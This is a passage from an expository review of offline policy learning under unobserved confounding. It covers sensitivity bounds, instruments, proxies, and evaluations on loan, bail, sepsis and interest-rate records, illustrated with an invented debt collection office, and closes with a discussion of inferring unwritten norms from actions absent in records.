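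A bound is sharp if no tighter one is valid under the same assumptions. Hess, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive a direct formula for sharp bounds when there is one decision and any number of separate actions. Their version of $\Gamma$ compares the odds at each hidden value with the odds in the record as a whole. The overall odds in the example are 0.45/0.55 = 0.82, so their $\Gamma$ is 1.91 where Rosenbaum's is 3.5. A given value of $\Gamma$ represents a stronger hidden factor in their version than in Rosenbaum's.

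For the lowest possible value, the formula gives extra weight to the worst recorded outcomes and less to the rest. Write $e$ for the recorded probability of the action. The lowest $1/(1+\Gamma)$ of the outcomes get the weight $c^+$ and the others get $c^-$, where

$$c^+ = \Gamma + (1-\Gamma)\,e, \qquad c^- = \frac{1}{\Gamma} + \Big(1-\frac{1}{\Gamma}\Big)e$$

In the example, weighting the lowest 34.4 percent of deductions by 1.5 and the rest by 0.74 gives the lower bound, 50. Giving the extra weight to the best outcomes instead gives the upper bound, 75.4.

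An office can then choose the policy with the best lower bound. This resembles the pessimism of the earlier methods, but it guards against unrecorded reasons rather than sparse data. In the example, the office would keep the instalment plan, which is worth 55 for certain, rather than switch to deductions, which have a lower bound of 50.

This caution reduces the policy's benefit when the hidden factor is weak. In simulations with a true $\Gamma$ of 2, policies learned with Hess and colleagues' method improved on random choice by 1.12, compared with 1.30 for an ordinary doubly robust method. Their method did better at higher values, with improvements of 0.89 against 0.18 at a $\Gamma$ of 6, and 0.30 against 0.04 at 16. Hess and colleagues gave their method the correct $\Gamma$ in these simulations, but it also outperformed the doubly robust method in a separate test where they set $\Gamma$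 to 100 and the true value was 7.

They also took data from a randomised stroke trial, removed patients in a way that tied treatment to blood pressure, and deleted the blood pressure column. Their method learned the best policy of those compared, but it did poorly when $\Gamma$ was set very low.

Like the estimators above, these bounds require every action to have a positive probability in the record. They also cover only one decision, but in debt collection the hidden factor can affect decisions every month.

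### A hidden factor in every decision

Namkoong and colleagues use a small example to show how quickly the problem grows. In debt collection terms, suppose half the debtors will pay whatever the office does and the other half never will, so phone calls have no effect. Clerks can guess who will pay slightly better than chance. Each month they phone 58.6 percent of those who will pay and 41.4 percent of those who won't, which corresponds to a $\Gamma$ of 2.

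Of the debtors whom clerks phoned in the first month, 58.6 percent will pay. After twelve months, the share is 98.5 percent among those phoned every month and 1.5 percent among those never phoned. An ordinary estimate is therefore that constant phoning makes nearly everyone pay, although the true rate is 50 percent under any policy. After $T$ decisions, the hidden factor multiplies the odds of payment among debtors who were always phoned by $\Gamma^{T/2}$, which here is $2^6 = 64$.

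Worst-case intervals for a new policy's value must account for the unrecorded reasons behind past decisions. If one decision's weight can be wrong by a factor of up to 2, a crude bound on the product of twelve such weights has to allow for a factor of 4,096. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, call such an approach "exponentially conservative". If the process never ends, the interval can keep widening forever.

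Namkoong and colleagues' method therefore assumes that a hidden factor affects only one decision, and that the analyst knows which one. This can be reasonable when an expert makes the first decision on a personal impression and the staff then follow a written protocol. They tested the method in two medical simulators, each with one confounded decision. Their evidence on confounding at every step is the small example above.

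The first simulator models sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, over at most five decisions. Unrecorded conditions influence whether a doctor gives antibiotics on arrival, while later treatment follows recorded vital signs. A policy that always starts with antibiotics does better than one that never starts with them, but ordinary estimates exaggerate the advantage. When the true strength of the hidden factor was $\Gamma = 5$, the new bounds supported the right conclusion for every assumed $\Gamma$ up to 5.6, while cruder bounds stopped supporting it at 1.75.

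The second simulator draws on a randomised trial of children with autism who speak little. One policy starts with a therapist and adds a speech-generating device after twelve weeks for children who respond slowly, while the other uses the device throughout. Namkoong and colleagues made the week-12 decision depend on a clinician's unrecorded sense of who would benefit. In a version where the first policy was worse, an ordinary estimate wrongly rated it higher at a true $\Gamma$ of only 2. The new bounds showed that a hidden factor of that strength could explain the whole apparent advantage.

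In another version the first policy really was better, and the bounds confirmed this up to a $\Gamma$ of 4.2. Even when the data had no hidden factor, the bounds could rule out a reversal only up to a $\Gamma$ of 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the cruder bounds.

The assumption that unrecorded reasons influenced only one decision fits debt collection poorly if clerks speak to debtors every month. It would fit better if a senior clerk routed each new case on instinct and software made every later decision from recorded fields. Namkoong and colleagues leave open the case of two to five confounded decisions, where the optimisation problem is much harder. They also found that beyond about ten steps, too few recorded histories match the new policy for reliable estimates, even without confounding.

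### Bounds for a process without an end

Kallus and Zhou avoid multiplying weights along each history by working with a coverage ratio for each state, $w(s)$, based on the long-run share of time that each policy spends there. The ratios must satisfy a balance condition:

$$w(s') = \mathbb{E}\left[\, w(s)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)} \;\middle|\; s' \right]$$

The average runs over recorded moves into state $s'$. The analyst doesn't know $\pi_\beta(a \mid s,u)$, but $\Gamma$ (in Hess and colleagues' version) limits how far it can be from the recorded probability. Each set of probabilities that fits the record and this limit gives a possible set of ratios, and therefore a possible long-run average reward. The lowest and highest of these rewards are the ends of the interval. Kallus and Zhou prove that this interval is sharp and that the estimated bounds approach the true ones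 as the record grows.

The tradeoff is that past actions must not influence the hidden factor. It can be a fixed trait of the person or something drawn at random at each step. A debtor's spare cash doesn't meet this condition, because a wage deduction uses it up. Illness might meet it, unless the letters and calls make the debtor sicker.

The calculation is also demanding, because an exact reformulation grows faster than exponentially with the number of states. Larger problems therefore need approximations, and Kallus and Zhou say that infinite state spaces need further work. They tested the bounds on a random walk between two states and on a windy grid of nine squares, where the people in the record could feel the wind but the analyst could not see it. New York's record, with 200 features per taxpayer, is far beyond the sizes they tested. They recommend using the bounds to decide whether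 to collect more data or run a randomised trial, and warn against treating them as a substitute for either.

Rawat describes a later method that builds similar protection into fitted Q-iteration. Each Bellman update subtracts an amount to account for the worst effect a hidden factor could have on the next value. The method scales better, but it also assumes that past actions do not affect the hidden factor.

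### Instruments

Bounds allow for the hidden factor's influence, but an instrument can sometimes remove that influence altogether. An instrument is a recorded variable that changes how often people take an action, has no connection with the hidden factor, and affects the outcome only through that action.

Suppose the office assigns files at random to a strict clerk and a lenient one. The strict clerk orders deductions for 80 percent of debtors with cash and 50 percent of those without, while the lenient clerk does so for 40 and 10 percent. Their combined rates are the same 60 and 30 percent as before. Everyone else still gets the instalment plan worth 55.

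The strict clerk uses deductions in 65 percent of cases and collects 59.25 on average. The lenient clerk uses them in 25 percent and collects 61.25. With $Z$ for the clerk, the Wald estimator divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in how often they take the action:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[r \mid Z = \text{strict}] - \mathbb{E}[r \mid Z = \text{lenient}]}{P(\text{deduction} \mid Z = \text{strict}) - P(\text{deduction} \mid Z = \text{lenient})} = \frac{59.25 - 61.25}{0.65 - 0.25} = -5$$

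A deduction therefore brings in 5 less than the plan, or 50, which is correct. The analyst needs no information about anyone's cash.

The estimate is correct only because the strict clerk's extra deductions fall equally on both groups. Suppose instead that the strict clerk orders deductions for 70 percent of debtors with cash and 60 percent of those without, while the lenient clerk orders them for 50 percent of debtors with cash and none of those without. Each clerk's overall rate stays the same, as do the combined rates of 60 percent for debtors with cash and 30 percent for those without, but the estimate becomes −30. Most of the extra deductions now go to people without cash, so the estimate mainly reflects the effect on them. Rawat reviews a method for sequences of decisions that excludes this problem by assuming that the hidden factor adds the same amount to what happens next, whatever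 action is taken. Spare cash violates that assumption too, because it greatly affects the outcome of deductions but does not affect the outcome of the plan.

The other conditions can also fail. If the strict clerk also phones more often or speaks more harshly, the clerk affects payments in other ways too. If a manager gives the strict clerk the difficult files, the assignment of clerks is related to the hidden factor. Rawat's medical example uses a family's travel time to a specialist hospital as an instrument for admitting a newborn to intensive care. That works only if travel time has no effect on the child's health apart from its effect on admission.

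### Proxies

A proxy is a recorded variable that partly reflects the hidden one. Suppose 80 percent of debtors with spare cash have a savings account, compared with 20 percent of the others, and the record shows who has one. Adjusting for the account as if it were the cash itself removes only a third of the error. Recorded deductions bring in an average of 88.9 from debtors with an account and 33.3 from those without, and half of all debtors have an account, so the adjusted estimate is 61.1.

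Proximal methods use two proxies to remove the rest. They solve for a bridge function, which assigns a number to each value of one proxy so that the numbers average to the right result within each hidden group. In the example, the numbers are 133.3 for debtors with an account and −33.3 for those without. The average among debtors with cash is 0.8 × 133.3 − 0.2 × 33.3 = 100, and the average among the others is 0. The average across everyone is 50, which is the true value.

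The analyst cannot see the hidden groups, so a second proxy, such as a remark in the file that the debtor has bought a new car, is needed to find those two numbers. Among cases with a recorded deduction, those with the remark and those without it differ in average payment and in the share of debtors with savings accounts. This gives two equations for the two unknown numbers.

This method requires that the two proxies be related only through the hidden factor. Once we control for the cash, the remark must also have no link with payment, and the savings account must have no link with the clerk's decision. The method fails if the clerk sees the savings account in the file and orders a deduction because of it. Kallus and Zhou also observe that such methods need a proxy for every hidden factor, so a proxy for cash would not deal with illness.

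The method can do well when its conditions hold. Rawat reports that Andrew Bennett and Nathan Kallus tested it in a sepsis simulator where doctors know whether a patient has diabetes but the record shows this only in part. Their estimator ranked policies correctly in 82 to 100 percent of test cases where ordinary estimators failed. The simulator guaranteed suitable proxies, but Taufiq warns that the proxies in many real settings may not meet the conditions.

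An instrument or a proxy can also only help if the records include some uses of the action. If neither the strict clerk nor the lenient one has ever told a debtor's neighbours about the debt, comparing the two clerks can't show how much money telling them would bring in.

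## Tests on real lending, court, hospital and central bank records

Researchers have tested learned policies on records of car loans, bail hearings, intensive care and interest rates. None of the studies in this section applied the new policy to real borrowers, defendants, patients or economies, so each result depends on how the researchers filled in outcomes that nobody observed. The main loan, bail and sepsis studies date from 2017 to 2022 and are old by the field's standards, though later work has returned to the same loans and to the same problem in bail.

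### A car lender's interest rates

Khraishi and Okhrati (*Offline Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing of Consumer Credit*, 2022) used records of about 200,000 car loan applications that an American online lender approved between 2002 and 2004. They described each application with 16 features, such as the credit score, the loan amount and a competitor's rate. Each record also includes the interest rate offered and whether the applicant took the loan. They trained CQL on applications up to May 2004 and tested it on the 21,471 from June to August.

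The action is the interest rate, and the expected profit from offering it is

$$r = p(\text{accept}) \times \big[(1 - PD)(\text{payments} - \text{capital cost}) - 0.5\,PD \times \text{capital cost}\big]$$

where $PD$ is the probability that the borrower defaults and 0.5 is the share of the capital cost the lender then loses. The record contains neither number. Khraishi and Okhrati estimated $PD$ from credit scores using a different dataset, and took the loss of one half from an earlier study.

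The chance of acceptance is harder to estimate, because the record shows each applicant's answer to only one rate. Khraishi and Okhrati fitted a logistic regression that predicts acceptance from the rate and the other features, and used this demand model to score the new policy. CQL's rates brought in an estimated 21 percent more profit than the lender's. They averaged 5.9 percent, compared with the lender's 6.8 percent, and typically differed from the old rate by less than 15 percent of its value.

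This gain depends heavily on one coefficient in the demand model, which implies that each extra percentage point of interest cuts the odds of acceptance by almost half. About 26 percent of applicants in the test period took the loan. For an applicant with a 26 percent chance of accepting at an interest rate of 6.8 percent, the model predicts a 38.5 percent chance at 5.9 percent, but no applicant in the record got both offers.

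The coefficient could be wrong because the lender may have set its rates for reasons that are not in the record. Khraishi and Okhrati could find no information on how it set them. They give the example of a borrower who has just lost a job and accepts an uncompetitive rate for fear of not getting another offer. If the lender charged such people more, the regression would underestimate how sensitive borrowers are to price.

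Khraishi and Okhrati scored the policy again with other demand models, including neural networks. The estimated gain ranged from 5 to 24 percent and averaged 13 percent. They used the same check on a standard industry method, which fits a demand model to the training data and then picks the rate that the model predicts will be most profitable for each applicant. Its estimated gain was 34 percent when the scoring model was the same type as the model that picked the rates. With other scoring models, the estimate fell as low as a 7 percent loss, and the average was a 12.6 percent gain. Picking the rates with the highest estimated profit tends to favour rates whose profit is overestimated, a problem known as the optimiser's curse, and a closely related scoring model may repeat the error.

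CQL's range is narrower partly because CQL stays closer to the old rates, where the demand models have data and tend to agree. The range is not a margin of error, because all the models learned from the same record and a hidden factor could bias them all in the same direction.

Khraishi and Okhrati also tried several fixed strengths for CQL's penalty. With the penalty close to zero, the policy set rates far from the lender's, and the estimated reward collapsed. Stronger penalties greatly increased the estimated reward and made training stable. This is direct evidence that extrapolation error can ruin a policy learned from real records, although the demand model also has to extrapolate when it scores unfamiliar rates. That matters less for rates below the lender's cost of funds, which lose money on every loan, than for very high rates, which do badly only if borrowers refuse them, as the model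 predicts.

One test replaced the applicants' real answers in about 30,000 California applications with answers drawn from five demand models in turn, so the best possible return was known. CQL earned between 84 and 92 percent of that return, compared with 57 to 88 percent for the lender's own rates. The industry method earned 99.8 percent when its assumed demand model was the true one. When a neural network generated the answers, the industry method earned 83.1 percent and CQL earned 84.0 percent. These comparisons show the effect of assuming the wrong demand curve, but they cannot test for confounding by an unrecorded trait, because the artificial answers depend only on the rate and recorded features.

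In this set-up, each step in the sequence is a new applicant, and today's rate may affect who applies tomorrow. Khraishi and Okhrati did not model that effect, so their scores treat every loan separately. The study therefore shows that a sequential method did well at single decisions, but not whether planning ahead helped.

### What other researchers got from the same loans

The same lender's records have produced very different estimates. In *Personalized Pricing with Invalid Instrumental Variables*, Miao, Qi and colleagues (2023) trained on the first 60,000 applications and tested on the other 148,085. They left out the competitor's rate to see how each method performs when a factor is missing. They define price as a sum of money, roughly what the borrower pays beyond the loan, and measure revenue without deducting defaults. They too scored the policies with a fitted demand model.

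| Policy | Estimated change from the lender's own result | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | +21% (5 to 24% under other demand models) | profit |
| Industry method, as tested by Khraishi and Okhrati | +34% (−7 to 34%) | profit |
| PRINT, the method proposed by Miao and colleagues | +7% | revenue |
| Importance weighting | −83% | revenue |
| Regression | −95% | revenue |

Two earlier studies, which also relied on demand models, estimated the possible gain at 38 and 47 percent. The test periods and measures differ, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods. They do show that we can conclude little from the historical record alone.

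The last two policies in the table set most of their prices near zero. Revenue from an applicant can't exceed the price, so these policies would score badly under almost any demand model. Miao and colleagues attribute the poor results partly to confounding. The regression also treated revenue as a parabola in price, which doesn't match the demand model they used for scoring.

PRINT is designed to remove the confounding by using the interest rate as an imperfect instrument, one that may also affect the borrower's decision directly. It requires that the unrecorded factors behind a borrower's sensitivity to price be separate from those that influenced the lender's pricing. Miao and colleagues say that analysts should judge whether this holds from knowledge of how the lender sets prices, but Khraishi and Okhrati could not find that information. The interest rate is also an awkward instrument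 because an instalment loan's total price follows almost directly from its rate, amount and term, so it is hard to say what it would mean for the rate to affect a borrower separately from the price.

*STEEL* (2023) learned another policy from these loans. The policy charges more when the credit score is lower, the term is longer or the competitor's rate is higher. These patterns are plausible, but many unprofitable policies would also show plausible patterns. *STEEL* acknowledges that offline tests of this kind are infeasible without assumptions about the model. Even a good fit to past sales may not be enough, because price sensitivity estimated from ordinary sales data can differ from what experiments measure, according to work that Miao and colleagues cite.

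### Bail and the outcomes nobody sees

The bail studies concern single decisions, so they can't show how errors build up over a sequence. Their rule is to release people whose predicted risk is below a threshold, which involves no Bellman updates. But the studies show particularly clearly what happens when past decisions determine which outcomes are observed.

Court records don't show how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, a gap that Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues described in 2017 in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Judges chose whom to release, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. But the outcome under jailing is known for everyone, including those who were released, because a defendant in jail can't skip court.

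Kleinberg and Lakkaraju use this asymmetry in the 2017 working-paper version of their study. Their data cover 758,027 defendants in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6 percent of them, and 15.2 percent of those released failed to appear in court. New York law required judges to consider only this risk, so the main analysis counts failures to appear and calls them "crime". The algorithm, a large collection of decision trees, predicted each defendant's risk from age, current charge and criminal record.

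Their more secure test, called contraction, starts with the most lenient fifth of judges, who released 82.9 percent of defendants, because the outcomes of everyone released are known. The researchers simulated jailing more of these defendants, starting with those the algorithm predicted were the highest risk, and compared the results with those of stricter judges who had heard similar cases. The next most lenient fifth of judges jailed 66 more people per thousand than the first group and had 9.9 percent fewer failures to appear. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing only 28 more per thousand. If it had jailed 66 more, the reduction would have been 20.1 percent.

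The algorithm only moves people from release to jail, so the test doesn't require guessing what jailed defendants would have done if released. But it assumes that strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju compared judges who sat in the same courthouse in the same month and on the same day of the week, and found no sign that the stricter ones had different caseloads.

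A subtler assumption is that lenient judges are no better than stricter ones at spotting danger that the record misses. If they were better, the people they released would be safer than they look on paper, and the algorithm would get credit for the judges' skill. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju trained a second model only on people released by the most lenient judges. It predicted the behaviour of people released by stricter judges about equally well, which suggests that the lenient judges were not better at spotting such danger.

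*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) calls contraction a heuristic, and uses instrumental variables to work out formally what can be learned from differences between decision-makers. The invented office could compare strict and lenient clerks in a similar way. But contraction also benefits from knowing in advance that a jailed defendant will not miss court, and none of the office's actions has a result that is known in advance.

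Most accounts of the study quote a larger gain from a weaker test, in which the algorithm ranks all defendants and decides every case. It therefore releases some people whom judges jailed. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju assigned these people the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. At the judges' own release rate, failures to appear fell by an estimated 24.7 percent. If failures to appear stayed the same, the share of defendants in jail could fall from 26.4 to 15.4 percent.

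This test assumes that people with similar records would behave alike, even though a judge jailed one and released the other. Kleinberg and Lakkaraju report similar results under fairly extreme assumptions about what judges might have seen. They also found that a model of the judges' usual decisions, based only on recorded facts, did better than the judges. When judges departed from their usual practice, they were apparently more often making mistakes than making good use of private information. In the invented office, by contrast, clerks knew from phone calls who had spare cash. The usefulness of unrecorded reasons varies between institutions and can't be determined solely from records that omit them.

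The estimates also assume that judges would always follow the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) notes that people frequently overrule algorithms. If judges did so, the results could be better or worse than estimated.

Kleinberg and Lakkaraju chose bail partly because the law limits what judges should consider. They warn against applying the same argument to sentencing, where judges also consider deterrence, retribution and remorse, none of which the data measure, so predicting reoffending better would not show that an algorithm's sentences were better. Even for bail, they checked other things that judges might care about, though only those that had been recorded, and found that a suitable ranking could also reduce every category of crime and racial disparities in jail.

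### How far a hidden reason could change the bail results

*Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung, Feller and colleagues, 2018) examines how much judges' unrecorded reasons could matter, using 165,055 cases of nonviolent offences from a large American city. Judges released 69 percent of these defendants without payment and set bail for the rest. Of those released without payment, 15 percent missed a court date, compared with 9 percent of those with bail.

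A program can learn the wrong policy when the record omits information that judges used. Suppose young men are the riskiest group, and judges demand bail from them but release everyone else. The record includes age but not gender. All the young defendants released are women, and 5 percent of them miss court, compared with 10 percent of older defendants. A program trained on released defendants would rate the young as safer, so it would release the young men and demand bail from older defendants.

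In real cases, the hidden factor might be a defendant's demeanour. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a study of a pretrial risk score, gives another example: how long someone has lived in the community. Jung and colleagues added one hidden number per defendant to their model and let it influence both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour. They gave every plausible strength of that influence some probability and calculated the range of results, rather than setting a fixed limit like the $\Gamma$ of the previous section.

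The range was narrow for policies close to what judges already did and widened as policies moved away from that. For a policy of releasing nearly everyone, the ordinary estimate of missed court dates fell below the range and was therefore probably too optimistic, presumably because judges had set bail for people riskier than their files suggested. After the adjustment for this hidden risk, some algorithmic policies still released more people than the judges did and had fewer missed court dates.

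Jung and colleagues checked their method on artificial versions of the data, in which the outcome under each decision was known. They hid most of the features, including, in one version, everything except age. The calculated ranges still contained the true results for the policies. An older method, in which the hidden factor could at most double or triple the odds, often missed them. The test is demanding, but the hidden factors were all ordinary facts from a court file, and a judge's impression of someone in the courtroom might have a different effect.

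The ranking of defendants may also be more reliable than the risk estimates. If a hidden factor makes everyone look half as risky as they are, the riskiest tenth is still the same group of people. If the office had enough staff to visit only one debtor in ten, it could use the ranking to choose whom to visit, but not to decide whether the visits were worth making.

Researchers are still working on how to handle the missing outcomes. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that the judge sets a bail amount, which the defendant then pays or doesn't. Whether an outcome is missing can therefore depend on the defendant's money as well as on the judge. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (2026) trained models with five ways of filling in the missing outcomes and evaluated those methods from a legal perspective. It argues that,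 when the outcome is missing, researchers can compare an algorithm only with human decisions, not with defendants' actual risk.

### Sepsis treatment

The hospital studies test policies on real sequences of decisions, in which a dose affects both the patient's condition and the doctors' later choices. Sepsis in intensive care accounts for about a third of hospital deaths, according to Namkoong and colleagues, and a public database of intensive care stays has made it a popular test case.

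The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which Matthieu Komorowski and colleagues introduced in 2018. Every four hours, it recommends a dose of intravenous fluid and a dose of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. It was trained with the patient's survival as its reward. Komorowski and colleagues estimated that it would do better than the doctors in the record, and found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses it would have recommended.

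Omer Gottesman and colleagues give several reasons to distrust evaluations of this kind, including the shortage of patients whose treatment matches what the policy recommends. If a policy agrees with the doctors on 80 percent of decisions, only about 7 percent of patients would get exactly the treatment it recommends over two days, or twelve decisions. With 30 percent agreement, the figure is about one patient in two million. An importance-weighted estimate can then depend on a few patients, even if the database contains tens of thousands.

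Comparing deaths by how closely doctors' treatment matched the policy has a different weakness. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a policy that always recommended very little treatment would match the doctors mainly when the patient was fairly well, and would appear to save lives.

Russell Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best treatment. Checks like this matter because learners are inherently biased towards rare treatments. Suppose that 80 percent of patients with some condition survive whatever dose they get. A common dose given to 1,000 patients will show a survival rate close to 80 percent. If ten rare doses are given to five patients each, there is a 98 percent chance that all five patients survive on at least one of those doses. The learner will nearly always choose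 a rare dose, although no dose is better than any other.

This is the model bias described earlier, so a larger database would help. A rule that excludes actions with very few rows would also remove most of the actions that wrongly appear best, but it would exclude any rare treatment that works.

Larger databases would still lack the unrecorded reasons for past decisions. Namkoong and colleagues note that emergency patients often arrive at a hospital that has no earlier records for them. A patient may have undiagnosed heart failure, which can delay the diagnosis of sepsis and the antibiotics, and make death more likely. The data would then make late antibiotics look more harmful than they are. Doctors can review a recommendation before anyone acts on it, and a hospital can run a randomised trial if the policy still looks promising.

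### Interest rates inside a fitted economy

A central bank can't experiment on its economy. In a Stanford course project, Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, therefore used the historical record to build a simulator, and trained their policies inside it. The record consists of quarterly US figures from 1955 to 2025, or fewer than 300 rows. They fitted the equation

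$$\mathbf{x}_{t+1} = A\,\mathbf{x}_t + B\,i_t + \boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$$

where $\mathbf{x}_t$ contains inflation, unemployment and the output gap (how far output is from its sustainable level), $i_t$ is the interest rate and $\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_t$ is a random shock. The tables of numbers $A$ and $B$ come from ordinary regression. In the standard version, a program could raise the rate by half a percentage point each quarter, lower it by the same amount or leave it alone, for up to 20 years. The reward was

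$$-\big[(\text{inflation} - 2)^2 + 0.5\,(\text{unemployment} - 4.5)^2 + 0.1\,(\text{change in rate})^2\big]$$

Of the nine learning methods implemented, simple Q-learning with a table did best, with an average score of −615. The Taylor rule, a standard formula that sets the interest rate from inflation and the output gap, scored −683, and never changing the rate scored −715. The difference between Q-learning and the Taylor rule could be chance, because scores varied widely between simulated histories, with standard deviations of 310 for Q-learning and 502 for the Taylor rule. With 100 to 200 histories per method, the difference is between 1.1 and 1.6 standard errors.

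The program can try any move in the simulator and see a result, so its value estimates need not add much extrapolation error. The extrapolation already happened in the regression.

Suppose the regression finds that each percentage point on the interest rate lowers next quarter's inflation by 0.1 points, and that the rate never exceeded 10 percent in the data. The simulator will then predict that a rate of 30 percent lowers inflation by 3 points, without accounting for bank or borrower failures. (These numbers are invented.) Forty half-point rises in a row, each of an ordinary size, would take the rate from 10 to 30 percent in ten years. The reward would barely discourage this, because it subtracts only 0.025 for each half-point change and nothing for a high rate.

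A conservative method would not detect the problem if it measured coverage by counting simulated rows, because the simulator can generate any number of them. To detect it, the method would have to measure how far each simulated situation is from the real quarters in the original record.

The regression can also be confounded. Central banks raise rates when they expect inflation, partly because of forecasts and reports that these four series leave out. If inflation then rises as expected, the regression will understate how much higher rates reduce it, and may even estimate that they increase it. A program trained in that simulator would choose rates based on this wrong estimate.

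Wang, Feinstein and Chen acknowledge that, because they trained and tested in the same fitted model, their scores mainly reflect how well each method optimises under known dynamics. The scores don't measure how a policy would cope with a structural break, a rare crisis or people changing their behaviour in response to the policy. In the loan study, scoring the industry method with other demand models revealed a similar overlap between training and testing. A central bank study could also fit several models of the economy and test each policy in the models it was not trained on. Agreement between the models would still be weak evidence about interest rates absent from the data used to fit them.

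### What each kind of record can establish

The studies differ most in how much a researcher can learn without a fitted model of the missing outcomes.

| Record | Outcomes it contains | Outcomes researchers had to supply | Basis for judging the new policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car loans | each applicant's answer to one rate | answers to all other rates | a demand model |
| Bail, contraction test | court appearance of everyone lenient judges released | none | similar cases before stricter judges |
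| Bail, full ranking | court appearance of everyone judges released | behaviour of people in jail | defendants with similar files |
| Sepsis | survival after the treatment each patient got | survival after any other treatment | patients whose treatment matched the policy |
| Interest rates | one country's history | every other course the economy could have taken | the model used for training |

The contraction test gives the strongest evidence because it compares only known outcomes. It supports only the conclusion that an algorithm could have made better choices than the stricter judges about which additional people to jail. The conclusion drawn from the full ranking goes further but is less certain. A lender could get evidence at least as good as the contraction test's by offering some applicants randomly chosen rates, within limits it considers fair.

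Most of the policies in these studies also choose among actions that people in the record had taken. Judges both released and jailed defendants, and doctors gave the rare doses at least a few times. The loan learner without a penalty comes closest to the office's problem, since nothing kept it near the rates that the lender had charged. But a demand model could still estimate what an unfamiliar rate would bring in because interest rates form a scale, and the notice to the neighbours has no natural place on one.

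## What a missing action says about unwritten norms

The invented debt collection office has never told a debtor's employer and neighbours about a debt. Suppose it has also never moved a debtor's payment date to the day after payday. The office's files have no rows for either action, although staff would find the first unacceptable and no one ever thought of the second.

### Why an action may be missing

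The example for each main reason comes from the work of Alvin Roth, an economist who designs systems for matching kidney donors with patients. The examples of horsemeat, dinner guests and kidney exchange are from *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets* (Roth, 2007). The other three are from *Popular repugnance contrasts with legal bans on controversial markets* (Roth and Wang, 2020).

| Reason | Example | If a program proposed the action |
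|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | California restaurants may not sell horsemeat, which voters banned in 1998 | it would break the law |
| Felt to be out of the question | dinner guests bring wine but do not offer to pay for the meal | it would offend people, though no law forbids it |
| Impossible | before in vitro fertilisation, no woman could carry a child genetically unrelated to her | nobody could do it |
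| Too costly | many kidney patients in the Philippines go without a transplant, which national insurance doesn't cover | patients would welcome it if somebody paid |
| Never thought of | two patients whose donors don't match them can swap donors, but hospitals hardly ever arranged this until economists and doctors organised it | patients would welcome it |
| Done but not recorded | prostitution is illegal in the Philippines but has an active black market | it would be nothing new |

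The office's rulebook would only partly help distinguish these reasons, because people write rules against things that somebody wants to do. California needed a law on horsemeat because some people wanted to eat it, whereas no legislature has had to stop guests from paying their hosts for dinner. If the rulebook doesn't mention telling the neighbours, that may be because no clerk ever needed a rule against it.

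### What more cases can show

Suppose an analyst considers three explanations for an action's absence. Before opening the files, the analyst gives a probability of 0.2 to "forbidden", by a written or unwritten rule, and 0.2 to "absent for another reason", such as nobody having thought of it. The remaining 0.6 goes to "permitted and used in 1 percent of cases". The first two explanations both predict that the action will never appear. Under the third, the chance of not seeing it in $n$ cases is $0.99^n$. Bayes' rule then gives

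$$P(\text{forbidden} \mid n \text{ cases without the action}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.99^{\,n}}$$

| Cases without the action | Forbidden | Absent for another reason | Permitted and used in 1% of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.600 |
| 100 | 0.323 | 0.323 | 0.354 |
| 500 | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | less than 0.001 |

The first 500 cases nearly rule out the third explanation. More cases can't raise the probability of "forbidden" above 0.5, because the two remaining explanations make the same prediction. If the analyst had started with 0.3 for "forbidden" and 0.1 for "absent for another reason", the limit would be 0.75, but the extra confidence would come entirely from the starting assumption. The record alone is not enough to distinguish a taboo from an oversight, so algorithms that infer prohibitions from what people avoided need a further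 assumption.

In practice, people break norms. If clerks broke this one in one case per thousand and always wrote it down, a record with no violations would be evidence against the norm. The probability of "forbidden" would be 0.37 after 500 cases and below 0.01 after 5,000, because the absence would suggest that the action was impossible or had never occurred to anyone. But clerks have good reasons not to record violations. If they never do, the probability again approaches 0.5 as cases accumulate.

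Asking a clerk about a missing action can provide more evidence of whether it is forbidden than reading another thousand files. Suppose a clerk would react with shock 90 percent of the time if the action is forbidden, and 10 percent of the time otherwise. After 500 cases without the action, one shocked reaction raises the probability that it is forbidden from about 0.5 to 0.9.

### Rules people follow without noticing

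The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri observes in *The Grammar of Society* that when a norm prohibits a behaviour, we usually don't see it, and we can't attribute its absence to the norm without finding out what people believe and expect. By her definition, people follow a social norm on the condition that they expect enough others to follow it and believe that others expect them to. A habit such as brushing one's teeth doesn't depend on either expectation.

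One clerk might refuse to tell the neighbours even if every colleague did it, which would make the refusal a personal moral rule. A second clerk might start as soon as the others did, and a third might never have considered it. All three would leave identical files, but they would react differently to a program that began sending notices.

An experiment suggests that many people resemble the second clerk. In *Do the right thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2007) used dictator games, in which one player decides how to divide money with another who has no say. They varied what the deciding players expected others to do and what they thought others considered right. When these beliefs conflicted, the first predicted the players' choices, while the second had no significant effect. Collecting debts differs greatly from dividing money in a laboratory, but if clerks behave similarly, a norm that has lasted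 ten years could weaken quickly once notices start going out.

Bicchieri adds that people often follow norms automatically and become aware of their reasons only when something challenges them. A clerk asked to list the rules of the job might therefore not mention the neighbours.

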